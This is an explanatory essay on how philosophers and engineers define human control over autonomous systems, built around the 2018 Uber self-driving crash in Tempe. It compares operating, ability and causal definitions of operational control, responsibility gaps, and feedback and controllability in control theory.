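# Operational control and other definitions of human control over autonomous systems

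## What is a definition of control supposed to settle?

Human control over autonomous systems is a topic in the philosophy of technology, engineering and law. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some period without a human directing each step, such as a self-driving car, a weapon that selects its own targets, or a software agent that works through a list of errands. Many people want humans to stay in control of such machines, but they mean different things by "control". The simplest meaning is operational control, which someone has if they operate the machine or can step in. Rival definitions depend on other conditions, for instance whether the machine's behaviour fits the right human reasons, or what its designers decided before anyone switched it on.

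### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's own software had been driving the car, a Volvo XC90, for about 19 minutes, while Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign fault, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

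| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software places a "bicycle" in the car's path, registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
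| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software; the car is travelling at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes |

More than four seconds passed between detection and emergency. The software tracked Herzberg throughout, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations and predicted her path again as that of an object standing still or travelling along its own lane. Its designers had also given it no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

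Uber had capped the software's braking at 0.71 g, although police tests at the site showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the cap allowed, the software waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If braking within the cap still could not prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact, and Uber relied on the person at the wheel to do so. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

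Vasquez had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She could have taken control at once by steering, braking or accelerating. She had spent 34 per cent of the time in motion looking down towards the console, and her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. Uber had also made inattention easier. It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely looked at the cabin video.

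*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) uses the collision to compare two ideas of control, but its table of the accident wrongly has the driver braking less than a second before impact. The car's data show a turn of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and braking only afterwards. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that the investigators' preliminary findings already put the braking after impact. The timing bears on whether Vasquez was doing any driving.

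Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed the file because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and returned the case, asking for expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". The local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) records both sides' arguments. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on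 the road. Her lawyers answered that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee, and said that she had been reading a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

### What hangs on the answer

Who was in control of the car? The software was steering, but Vasquez could have taken over at any moment, and Uber's engineers had written the braking rules and switched off the system that might have saved Herzberg. The investigators' wording doesn't settle the question either. Their report's title describes the vehicle as controlled by the driving software, while its statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez's failure to monitor it.

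A definition of control most obviously affects who is to blame. The prosecutor's argument works only if the person with the "one job" was really in charge of the car. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on criminal responsibility for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, treats the case as typical of a tendency to focus on the users of such systems and overlook the people who program them. Liability is broader than blame, since a company may owe compensation even when nobody deserves punishment. A definition also affects permission to deploy. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state's only requirement for operating the software was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. Whether a distracted driver satisfies such a rule depends on whether being able to direct the car is enough. Eight days after the crash, the governor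 had Uber's testing suspended.

The answer also affects design. Uber later left the Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee back in the car and fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Someone who thought Vasquez had all the control that mattered would have had little reason to do more than hire a more careful driver. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it addressed its recommendations to the federal regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none to safety drivers. The person fairly blamed for a death may not be the person best placed to prevent the next one, so a definition of control that suits a criminal court could work badly for a licensing office.

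### Responsibility and the gap

Control matters to blame because, on a standard view in moral philosophy, people are responsible for an action if and only if they are adequately aware of its consequences and have sufficient control over it. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) calls this view orthodox.

Vasquez's case raises questions about both conditions. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", so in the plain sense she did not know what was about to happen. Few people would excuse her for that, since it was her job to look, and Polk's phrase "would or should have seen" covers what she should have noticed. The control condition raises a similar question that gets less attention. Is it enough that she could have braked, or does it also matter what one can reasonably expect of someone who has watched a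 machine drive uneventfully for 19 minutes?

*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* proposes a threshold for programmers that combines the same two conditions: the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and the risk fell within the programmer's duties. In Tempe, Uber trained its safety drivers to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and the fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. These facts do not show that any individual programmer committed a crime, but they make it hard to say that nobody could have foreseen the car's behaviour.

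Other systems may be less predictable, and two papers made that possibility central to the debate. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that go on learning, such as those built on neural networks. He argued that their makers and operators are in principle unable to predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held morally or legally responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for some harms. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. He considered the candidates, including the weapon's designers and the officer who ordered its use, and found none satisfactory. A just war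 requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

Matthias starts from prediction, which appears to concern the knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* restates his argument in terms of control, saying that the less people can directly control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less one can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Whether that follows depends on what control is. Veluwenkamp and colleagues attribute to both Matthias and Sparrow the ability definition, on which people have operational control of a system as long as they are physically capable of intervening in it. If control is only this ability, a responsibility gap may arise wherever nobody can intervene. Many of these gaps shrink if control can also include earlier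 choices, such as where to send a machine or how hard it may brake.

Some philosophers doubt that the gap is as serious as it sounds. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem where it does occur. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the term covers four different worries: who is culpable, who owes the people affected an explanation, who must answer to the public, and who has the duty to prevent harm. Tempe is a poor example of a gap in Matthias's sense, because the braking rule and the discarded tracking history were design choices, not learned behavior. It better illustrates the opposite danger, that under a thin definition of control there is never a gap, because someone within reach of the brake always counts as in control and can be left to carry the blame for everybody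 else.

### One concept, several conceptions

People who disagree this much about who controlled the car may not be talking about the same thing. Philosophers distinguish between a concept and its conceptions. Veluwenkamp and colleagues take this distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who observed that people with opposed principles of justice still share the idea of principles that assign basic rights and duties. That shared and partly indeterminate idea is the concept. Each precise way of spelling it out is a conception, such as Rawls's own, justice as fairness. Similarly, "whoever is steering" and "whoever could take the wheel" are two conceptions of control, and two people who hold them can agree on every fact about Tempe and still disagree about who controlled the car.

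A conception of control is usually a set of conditions. A condition is necessary if nobody has control without meeting it, and sufficient if everybody who meets it has control. Suppose someone proposes that a person controls a car if and only if that person is in the driver's seat. A driver asleep in the seat shows that the condition is not sufficient, and someone driving the car remotely shows that it is not necessary. Much of the argument over control consists of counterexamples like these.

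How strongly a counterexample counts against a definition depends on what the definition is for. Conceptual analysis tries to describe a concept as people now use it, so a clear clash with usage is strong evidence against a proposal. Conceptual engineering assesses the concept and tries to improve it, so its practitioners can reply that the usage is wrong, or at least unhelpful, and that people would do better to speak differently. Veluwenkamp and colleagues see much of the recent philosophy of control as conceptual engineering, though it doesn't go by that name. Following the philosopher Herman Cappelen, they distinguish two ways in which a concept can be defective. Its meaning may be flawed, for instance because it is inconsistent, or the concept may do moral or social harm even though its meaning is sound, as a concept of marriage does if it excludes same-sex couples.

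Conceptual engineering risks changing the subject. If a manufacturer defined control of a car as holding its insurance policy, every insured car would count as under human control, but this would not give people the control they had asked for. There is no agreed test for when a revision has gone too far. Veluwenkamp and colleagues require only that two conceptions of one concept be similar enough, but do not specify what counts as similar enough. They also ask whether the best conception in one setting must be the best in all settings, which matters because people apply the word "control" to both cars and weapons.

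### What a definition has to do

Whatever the project, a definition of control has to be coherent before it can be useful to a court or an engineer. Coherence here means four things.

A definition of control must be consistent. Suppose a rule states that exactly one party controls a car at any time, that the party moving the car has control, and that a licensed driver on board always has control. In the 2018 Tempe crash, an automated system was moving the car while a licensed driver was on board. Under the rule, both had control, which contradicts the requirement that only one party has it.

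A definition of control must not be circular. "A person controls a machine if they can bring it under control" explains nothing. Defining control as whatever makes a person responsible risks a subtler circularity, because a court cannot then cite control as its reason for holding that person responsible.

A definition of control must state who controls what, and when. "The car was under human control" does not specify whether the human was Vasquez or an engineer, whether that person controlled the steering or the outcome, or whether they did so six seconds before impact or in the month when Uber wrote the braking rule. Until the definition specifies these things, two careful people can apply it to the same record and reach different verdicts. This has happened with operational control, which Calvert and colleagues say Vasquez did not have, although she did have it under the ability definition.

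A definition of control must also be neither too broad nor too narrow. If everyone whose acts affected the outcome had control, then so did whoever laid the decorative brick path on the median at Tempe, which looked like a walkway and which the city removed after the crash. If only someone applying force to the wheel or pedals has control, then an ordinary driver loses it whenever the car coasts down a straight road.

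A definition can meet all four demands and still be the wrong one to write into a rule. People want human control chiefly to lower risk and assign responsibility fairly, and a definition is normatively adequate if applying it serves those purposes. Suppose a regulator required that someone in every test car be physically able to brake. An inspector could check this in a minute, and Uber's car would have passed. But the NTSB found that research consistently shows humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and even worse when failures are rare. Such a rule might therefore do little for safety while ensuring that there is always someone to charge with a crime. A definition can also name the right purposes but be too vague to apply. An inspector told to check for "enough control to make the machine safe and its users fairly answerable" would not know what to look for.

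## What is operational control, and is it coherently defined?

The word "operational" came into this debate from the psychology of driving. The Dutch psychologist John Michon began studying road users in the early 1960s. He recalls in *Traffic and Safety* that one of his concerns was how to describe a driver's perceptual, operational and tactical skills in one coherent model. In a 1985 paper, summarised by Calvert and colleagues, he divided driving into three levels. The strategic level is planning the trip, such as choosing a route or deciding to go by car at all. The tactical level consists of manoeuvres, such as overtaking or changing lanes. The operational level is the physical action that moves the vehicle at any one moment, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake.

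Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, call Michon's notion of control very popular in engineering and traffic psychology. This makes sense because one person works at all three levels in an ordinary car, so a psychologist can describe what that person does without having to ask which level makes them the driver.

Automation divides the levels between people and software. In Tempe, Uber had chosen the test route, while the software picked the lane and turned the wheel. Some of the people who mattered most have no obvious place in the scheme. Vasquez's job was to watch, which is not one of the levels. Uber's engineers had decided an operational matter, that the car would wait one second before an emergency manoeuvre, but they did so before the trip, when they weren't operating the car.

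Another problem is that traffic researchers also call the three levels navigation, guidance and control, so "control" can mean the whole of driving or only its lowest level. In the narrower sense, whoever works the pedals is in control by definition, so calling them "in control" doesn't establish who was in charge.

Calvert and colleagues concentrate on the operational level because a failure there immediately makes the vehicle move wrongly. That is true, but an error at a higher level can also cause a wrong movement. Uber's software repeatedly predicted the wrong path for Herzberg, and a car that correctly follows a wrong prediction can still hit someone.

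### Three definitions under one name

Calvert and colleagues use the lowest level to test who controls a vehicle. They adopt the operating definition, on which a person has operational control only while performing the driving task. They apply it to the Tempe crash and to two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, one with a truck's trailer in Florida in 2016 and one with a parked police car in California in 2018. They conclude that the software had operational control in all three cases and the drivers did not, because no driver was physically doing anything that led or could lead to an immediate change in the car's movement. The drivers were probably not using the pedals, and even a hand on the wheel would not have counted, since it would have exerted no significant force.

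On the ability definition, the same three drivers had operational control, because each was physically capable of intervening. Veluwenkamp and colleagues call this the engineering conception of control. Their example is someone in the driver's seat of a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. That person has operational control, and so is potentially responsible if something goes wrong. They also use the definition to argue that if nobody can intervene in a fully autonomous car, nobody meets the control condition for responsibility, which becomes a reason to forbid such cars. This doesn't strictly follow from their wording, "as long as one is physically capable of intervening", because that only makes the ability to intervene sufficient for control, and the argument for a ban requires it to be necessary too.

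Under the causal definition, an agent has operational control of an outcome if and only if the agent "is (or has been) able to causally influence" it. Van de Poel's *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* (2025) quotes this definition from Herman Veluwenkamp's *Impactful Conceptual Engineering* (2025). Veluwenkamp presents it as the dominant conception of control for self-driving cars, although Calvert and colleagues, who also write about cars, use a much narrower one.

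These definitions are about different things. The operating definition is about a vehicle's movement at a given moment, and the ability definition is about a system. The causal definition is about an outcome, such as a death, which may come long after anyone last touched the system. The definitions give the following results for the Tempe collision.

| Who or what | Operating definition | Ability definition | Causal definition |
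|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, the safety driver | No, until she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact | Yes, throughout | Yes |
| Uber's software | Yes, until she turned the wheel | Unclear, since it was running the car and not intervening in it | Yes, if software can be an agent |
| Uber's engineers | No | Yes while they could still change the software; not during the trip, unless they had a remote link | Yes |
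| Herzberg, the pedestrian | No | No, unless making the software react counts as intervening | Yes |

For almost the whole trip, Vasquez had control under the ability definition but not under the operating definition, and no further evidence about the crash could resolve this disagreement. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Under the operating definition, she had control before the impact only during that time, in which the car, at 39 mph, travelled about 35 centimetres.

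Part of the conflict comes from confusing having control with using it. In *The Shape of Agency*, a book on the philosophy of action, Shepherd (2021) distinguishes possessing control from exercising it. Using that distinction, one could say that Vasquez possessed control of the car for the whole trip but exercised it only in the last fiftieth of a second. Both sides could accept this description, but neither uses it. Calvert and colleagues deny that she was "in operational control", whereas Veluwenkamp and colleagues' definition implies that she had it. Both papers then discuss who may be responsible.

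Van de Poel distinguishes specific concepts, each tailored to its own purpose, from rival conceptions of a single concept. Specific concepts can usually coexist without contradiction, as democratic control and the control of a thermostat do, while rival conceptions often contradict each other. The definitions of operational control look like rival conceptions, rather than different ideas that share a name, because they apply to the same setting and serve the same arguments about responsibility.

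### Operating the machine

The operating definition gives the clearest verdicts in the table, but Calvert and colleagues don't apply it consistently. They say that operational control is control over the "dynamic driving task", a term they take from SAE International, an engineering association that ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. They place the three crashed cars at level 2, at which the car steers and sets its speed while the driver monitors the road. They explain that the driver performs the dynamic driving task at that level, because the software does only part of it. So the driver performs the dynamic driving task but lacks operational control, which is supposed to be control over that task. Their overview of who controls what is less definite, listing the software "(+ driver)" for levels 1 to 3.

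We can resolve the inconsistency by being more specific. The software controlled the steering and the speed, and Vasquez's job was to watch for hazards, which Calvert and colleagues at one point call an "observatory control task". But this doesn't answer the original question of which of the two matters when the car hits someone.

Coasting drivers, who apply no force to the wheel or pedals, are a harder problem. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar case in *The Problem of Action* (1978), an essay on the difference between what people do and what merely happens in their bodies. His driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction as it rolls downhill, and so touches nothing. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to correct its course and could do so fairly effectively.

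Frankfurt also wanted the guidance to be the person's own. When a person's pupils widen in the dark, they are guided by a mechanism inside the person, not by the person. A car that corrects its own drift towards the edge of the lane seems similar, since something other than the driver guides it back, and the driver may not have noticed the drift.

If control means guidance in this sense, the coasting driver is in control and a driver who has fainted is not. A safety driver who watches the road with a foot over the brake is also in control, because they guide the car even while the software steers. On the operating definition, that person controls nothing until they intervene.

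Vasquez's case is a harder test of the idea. She was in a position to brake, and presumably would have braked if she had seen Herzberg in time. If standing ready requires only that, she was guiding the car even though she wasn't watching the road, but if it also requires watching the road, she wasn't guiding it. The stricter reading seems better, although Frankfurt's example of a downhill driver who is satisfied with how the car is moving doesn't settle the case of a driver who has looked away.

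Frankfurt's idea also fails for control that ends when the action begins. A darts player who hits the bullseye time after time has excellent control over where the dart lands, but can't correct its course once it has left the hand. (Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control" sounds similar but concerns the mechanism behind an action, not readiness to correct it.)

### Influencing the outcome

Every row of the table meets the causal definition, which is a bad sign because the definition ought to single someone out. Herzberg could have waited before crossing, so she was able to influence the collision and, under this definition, had operational control of the event that killed her. So did anyone on the road that night who could have delayed the car by a few seconds. A defender might accept this and add that control isn't blame, since blame also depends on what people knew and what they owed to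 others. But then control hardly helps to identify who is to blame, and the other conditions have to do so.

Wheeler notes in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on self-governing machines, that it can be rational to give up control on purpose. Discussing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's treatment of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), Wheeler mentions the racquet flip that decides who serves first in tennis. Whoever flips the racquet causes it to land as it does, and a slightly harder flip might have changed the result. The causal definition therefore implies that this person controls who serves, which would make the flip pointless.

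A person may also be able to influence an outcome in only one direction. Suppose a saboteur loosens a wheel nut on a test car and walks away. He has made a crash more likely, but he can't choose when or where it will happen, or prevent it if he changes his mind. Or suppose a passenger's only pedal is an accelerator. She can make a collision worse but not milder. It would be odd to reassure the public that the car was under human control because she was on board. Yet she and the saboteur can both influence the outcome, so both have operational control of it.

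The words "or has been" create a separate problem. A driver whose car is sliding sideways on ice has lost control of it. But the driver was able to influence where the car ends up, for instance by slowing down a minute earlier, so the causal definition counts the driver as still in control. Under this definition, nobody who has ever had control of an outcome can lose it. An engineer who left Uber's project years before the crash would still be in control of the collision if she could once have changed something that mattered to it.

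An earlier version of the definition escapes these cases. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, state two rules about what a speaker ought to accept:

- Someone who says that a person is responsible for an outcome ought to accept that the person is in control of it.
- Someone who says that a person is in control of an outcome ought to accept that the person is, or has been, able to influence it causally.

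The rules imply that control requires influence, but not that influence is enough for control, so neither Herzberg nor the saboteur is a counterexample to them. The 2025 version introduced the over-inclusion by using "if and only if."

The one-way version has its own weakness, which is that its rules do not yield Sparrow's conclusion that nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven attribute this conception to Sparrow, who on their account assumes that responsibility would require direct control. They say it is clear why he reached his conclusion, because the weapon's autonomy rules out direct causal interaction by a human. But their rules do not contain the word "direct". An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has been able to influence whom it kills, because the officer could have kept it on the ground, and so meets the only condition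 on control that the rules state. To reach Sparrow's conclusion, one has to add "direct" to the rules and delete "or has been". The result is close to the ability definition, which Veluwenkamp and colleagues had attributed to him a year earlier.

Dennett himself required more than influence. In *Elbow Room*, he proposed that A controls B if and only if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A doesn't have to control everything that acts on B, and no controller does, as Wheeler reports from Dennett's discussion. For example, a footballer who allows for the wind can take a well-controlled free kick without controlling the wind.

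Dennett's definition does require a choice among states, which removes most of the counterexamples. The saboteur and the passenger with the accelerator can push the car towards harm but not away from it. The tennis player can't choose how the racquet lands. The driver on ice had a choice a minute ago but has since lost it, so the definition allows people to lose control. It also allows for degrees, since A's control of B is incomplete to the extent that A can't bring B into some of its normal states.

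This account also fits Herzberg's case better. Wheeler notes that one can sometimes control a thing that controls itself by arranging outside circumstances to which it will react predictably. A pedestrian can make a cautious self-driving car stop by stepping in front of it, but her control is slight because she cannot make it speed up or turn left. Herzberg lacked even that control because the software failed to predict her path.

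Whether the software had complete control of the car under this definition depends on which states count as normal. Uber's cap kept the software from braking as hard as the car could. If the hardest possible stop is one of the car's normal states, the software's control was incomplete where it mattered. If such a stop is too rare to count as normal, the software could have complete control of the car and still be unable to brake as hard as an emergency required. Neither answer is absurd, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also treats Vasquez the same way the ability definition does, because she could have put the car into any of its normal states, and Dennett's condition doesn't depend on whether she was watching the road.

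### Being able to step in

The ability definition doesn't require a person to know how to use the controls. A passenger who has never driven can seize the wheel of a car, and by this definition has operational control of it. Veluwenkamp and colleagues make a related point when they compare this conception with meaningful human control. Someone who is able to intervene but doesn't know how to do so appropriately can't make the system respond to their reasons. The definition could be changed to require knowledge, but it would then no longer be a definition in terms of physical capability, and an inspector would have to examine people as well as the controls.

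What a person can do also changes from one moment to the next. The car in Tempe could brake at 0.92 g, so at 39 mph it needed about 17 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in about one second. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least about a second before impact. When the alert sounded, 0.2 seconds before impact, Vasquez could still have pressed the brake, so on the ability definition she still controlled the car. But even an instant response would have slowed it by only about 4 mph, which would not have prevented the collision.

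A better version of the ability definition would name a result and a deadline. A person would have control at a given moment if they could make the machine do a particular thing within a set number of seconds. Vasquez was physically able to stop the car in time five seconds before impact, but not 0.2 seconds before. Two people with the same record of the crash could agree on both points. Under the original wording they might disagree, because "capable of intervening" doesn't specify which intervention.

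Veluwenkamp and colleagues raise a different kind of case in a footnote, and deadlines do not help with it. Miners and demolition crews speak of controlled explosions. A crew controls an explosion by making sure beforehand that it will have the intended result, and nobody can intervene once it has begun. If control requires the ability to intervene, there seem to be no controlled explosions.

A defender of the ability definition could reply that the crew gave up control when it fired the charges. This fits the definition, but it leaves out what people care about in a demolition, which is how reliably the building falls where the crew planned. A careful crew and a reckless one both lose the ability to intervene when they fire, but only the careful one brings about a controlled explosion. Similarly, if Uber's engineers had no remote link, they could not step in during the trip, but it would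 be strange to say that how carefully they had written the software made no difference to how well they controlled the car.

Shepherd bases his account of control on the match between plan and result. Following the philosopher Myles Brand, he takes a plan to consist of a set of actions, the order in which they depend on one another, and a specification of which results are the goals. Two people following the same cake recipe may therefore have different plans if one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe. Someone exercises control to the degree that their plan leads, in the right way, to behaviour that fits it. A person can perform every step well and still fall short by doing them in the wrong order.

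A single match between intention and outcome is weak evidence of control, because it can happen by luck. Shepherd's example is Frankie, a baseball player so bad that he often hits the tee when his coach puts a ball on it for him. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings hard, intending to hit a home run, and hits one. His intention helped cause exactly what he intended, but he had no control over it. Frankie would probably lack control under Dennett's definition too, because he can't hit the ball wherever he likes, but Shepherd's explanation is more precise. If Frankie had the same intention but the ball arrived one mph faster or an inch lower, or his muscles were slightly more tired, he would go back to missing it. A good batter would still hit the ball across many such changes.

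Shepherd turns this into a measure. One chooses a standard of success, L, and a large set of circumstances, C. The person's degree of repeatability is then a success rate:

repeatability for L across C = (cases in C in which the person reaches L or better) ÷ (all cases in C)

Volvo's simulation of the Tempe collision can illustrate the arithmetic, although Volvo tested a braking system and Shepherd's account is about agents. Let L be avoiding Herzberg, and let C be the 20 variants of her path. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them, so its score is 0.85. If L is the weaker standard of avoiding her or hitting her at less than 10 mph, the score is 1. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and with real ones both scores might have been lower.

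On this account, the demolition crew has control if its buildings reliably fall as planned, even though it can't stop them halfway. The darts player, whom Frankfurt's idea left out, also has control. The tennis player scores about one half whichever way she hopes the racquet will land, the same as chance. Herzberg had control over her own walking but not over the car, because she couldn't reliably make it do what she planned. Control also comes in degrees on this account, as it does in life.

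The drawback is that the score depends on C. Shepherd requires the set to be so large that adding cases barely changes the score, and he requires whoever selects it to state accurately what stays fixed and what varies. But he accepts that the selection will depend partly on the selector's theoretical interests. This hardly matters for Frankie, who would fail in any reasonable set.

Vasquez's degree of control depends on which cases C includes. If C contains only cases in which she watches the road, she would probably avoid most collisions like this one, given the NTSB's estimate of how much time an attentive driver had. If her attention varies as it does in people who have watched a machine drive for a long time without incident, her score falls, by an amount that nobody can work out from a single crash. A prosecutor would hold her attention fixed because paying attention was her job, while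 her lawyers would let it vary because no employer can expect it to stay fixed. Even if both sides stated their choice openly, as Shepherd asks, they would still disagree about how much control she had.

Negligence creates another difficulty. On Shepherd's account, an event is under an agent's control only if the agent's plan represents it as contributing to the plan. Nobody at Uber planned to hit a pedestrian, so neither Vasquez nor the engineers exercised control over the collision, however careless they were. We can still ask whether they could have carried out a plan to avoid it, but the answer again depends on C. Shepherd might not mind this, because he aims to explain what agents are and says his definitions may depart from ordinary usage. But it seriously limits the account's use in court, where much of the argument is about harm that no one intended.

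Shepherd also discusses a threat of circularity in his account. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a man intends to knock over a glass to distract someone. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks over the glass. His intention caused the outcome he intended, but in the wrong way. To exclude such cases, Shepherd says that the causation must be "non-deviant". He concedes that if this only means that the man must knock over the glass in a controlled way, the account amounts to defining control as doing things in a controlled way.

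He answers by first explaining possession of control as success that a person can repeat across varied circumstances, then using it to explain the rest. Roughly, causation is non-deviant when someone who possesses control carries out a plan in a normal way in the right circumstances. This account avoids circularity if one can identify normal ways of carrying out a plan without knowing which of them are controlled. Dennett's definition also depended on the word "normal".

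### The case for the simple notion

These repairs to the plain notion of control are hard to apply. Frankfurt's idea requires an investigator to find out whether a driver was ready to act, which is partly a question about the driver's mind. Dennett's requires someone to list a machine's normal states. Shepherd's measure requires many real or simulated trials and agreement about what to vary in them. Someone who has to write a rule for next year's test permits might reasonably prefer the plain notion, despite its faults.

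Operating a car is observable. Uber's car recorded, to a fraction of a second, when Vasquez turned the wheel and when she braked. Investigators who disagree about whether she deserved punishment can use that record to agree about when she began to operate the car. Physical ability, at least in its crude form, is easy to check without judging the driver's character or understanding.

The plain notion also involves no moral assumptions, since neither the operating definition nor the ability definition mentions duties, blame or good reasons. A court can therefore cite either kind of control as a ground for responsibility without circular reasoning, and regulators who disagree about ethics can still agree on who was in control.

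This defence helps the operating definition most and the causal definition hardly at all. No log records who was able to influence an outcome, because that depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently, possibly years before. The list of such people also has no natural end. The ability definition falls in between. An investigator can observe whether the brake works and is within a person's reach, but whether that person could have stopped the car in time is hypothetical and depends on speed, distance and reaction time.

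Calvert and colleagues consider operational control too narrow a concept. They write that, from its viewpoint, there was no gap in the three crashes because the software had control in each of them, and they conclude that a richer concept is needed. A defender could answer that the definition is only meant to identify what was moving the car, which it did, and not to determine who should have been watching or whether they had been given a fair chance to do so.

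On this modest reading, operational control is a coherent notion as long as people say which fact they mean. Uber's software was steering until the last fiftieth of a second before impact, and Vasquez was physically able to stop the car in time until about one second before impact. These statements are precise and compatible. They seem to contradict each other only when one person reports the first as "the software had operational control", another reports the second as "the driver had operational control", and both think they have said who was in charge.

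## What do engineers mean by control?

Engineers mostly ask whether a machine can reach and keep a desired condition, and rarely need to ask who desires it. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2008) defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Its diagram of a typical control system includes a person only as "operator input", an outside signal that sets the controller's goal. In this sense, Uber's software was controlling the car in Tempe, and would have been even if the driver's seat had been empty.

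### Feedback

A heater that runs on a timer for an hour every morning works in open loop, because the room's temperature has no effect on it. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the one somebody has set, and switching the heater on or off to reduce the difference. Åström and Murray call this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the machine) the central concept in control.

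Feedback compensates for conditions the designer couldn't know. A car with its throttle fixed in one position would slow down going uphill. The cruise control that Chrysler introduced in 1958 measured the car's speed and adjusted the throttle to maintain it, so it needed no advance information about the hills. Open-loop control, which uses no feedback, can still work very well when events are predictable, as it does for the demolition crew and the darts player in the previous section.

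Closing the loop can itself make a system oscillate or run away, and it lets sensor errors affect the machine's behaviour. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking guarded against such errors, but in a real emergency it took away a second of braking.

Uber intended the safety driver to act as a second loop around the first. She would watch the road, notice when the software was failing, and brake. The ability definition of operational control covers only the last step, braking. Vasquez's brake worked throughout the trip, but the loop failed at the first step because she was looking at the console.

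### Controllability

Some machines are impossible to control, whatever controller is used. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, a founding paper of modern control theory, Kalman asked which properties of a machine determine whether it can be controlled. He called the machine the "plant", and his first example is an automobile. Its inputs are the quantities someone can change, such as the position of the accelerator. Its state is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict its later behaviour, given the inputs.

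Kalman calls a system completely controllable if, from every state, some input can bring it to a chosen resting state in a finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes a more familiar wording of Kalman's, which requires that some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. The two definitions agree for the simple car below.

Suppose the car is on a straight road. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v, and its only input is the acceleration u:

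rate of change of p = v

rate of change of v = u

Kalman's test uses a vector d and a matrix F. The vector lists what the input changes directly. For the car, d is (0, 1), because acceleration changes speed but not position. The matrix describes how the state changes without any input. For the car, F turns any pair (a, b) into (b, 0), because speed changes position while the speed itself stays constant, so Fd = (1, 0). A plant with two state variables is completely controllable if and only if neither d nor Fd is a multiple of the other. The car passes because its pedals change its speed directly and its position through its speed. Engineers call this a rank test because they usually write the vectors as the columns of a matrix and check that its rank equals the number of state variables.

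Suppose a single remote signal gives two identical cars the same acceleration. This system fails the controllability test because its state has four variables, each car's position and speed, but the test produces only two independent vectors. The signal can bring either car to any position and speed, but it can't change the difference between their speeds. If one car starts out faster, the gap between them will keep changing whatever the operator does. IEEE's reference page *Controllability* describes systems that fail as having modes or state variables "that no input can influence".

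### Force, time and distance

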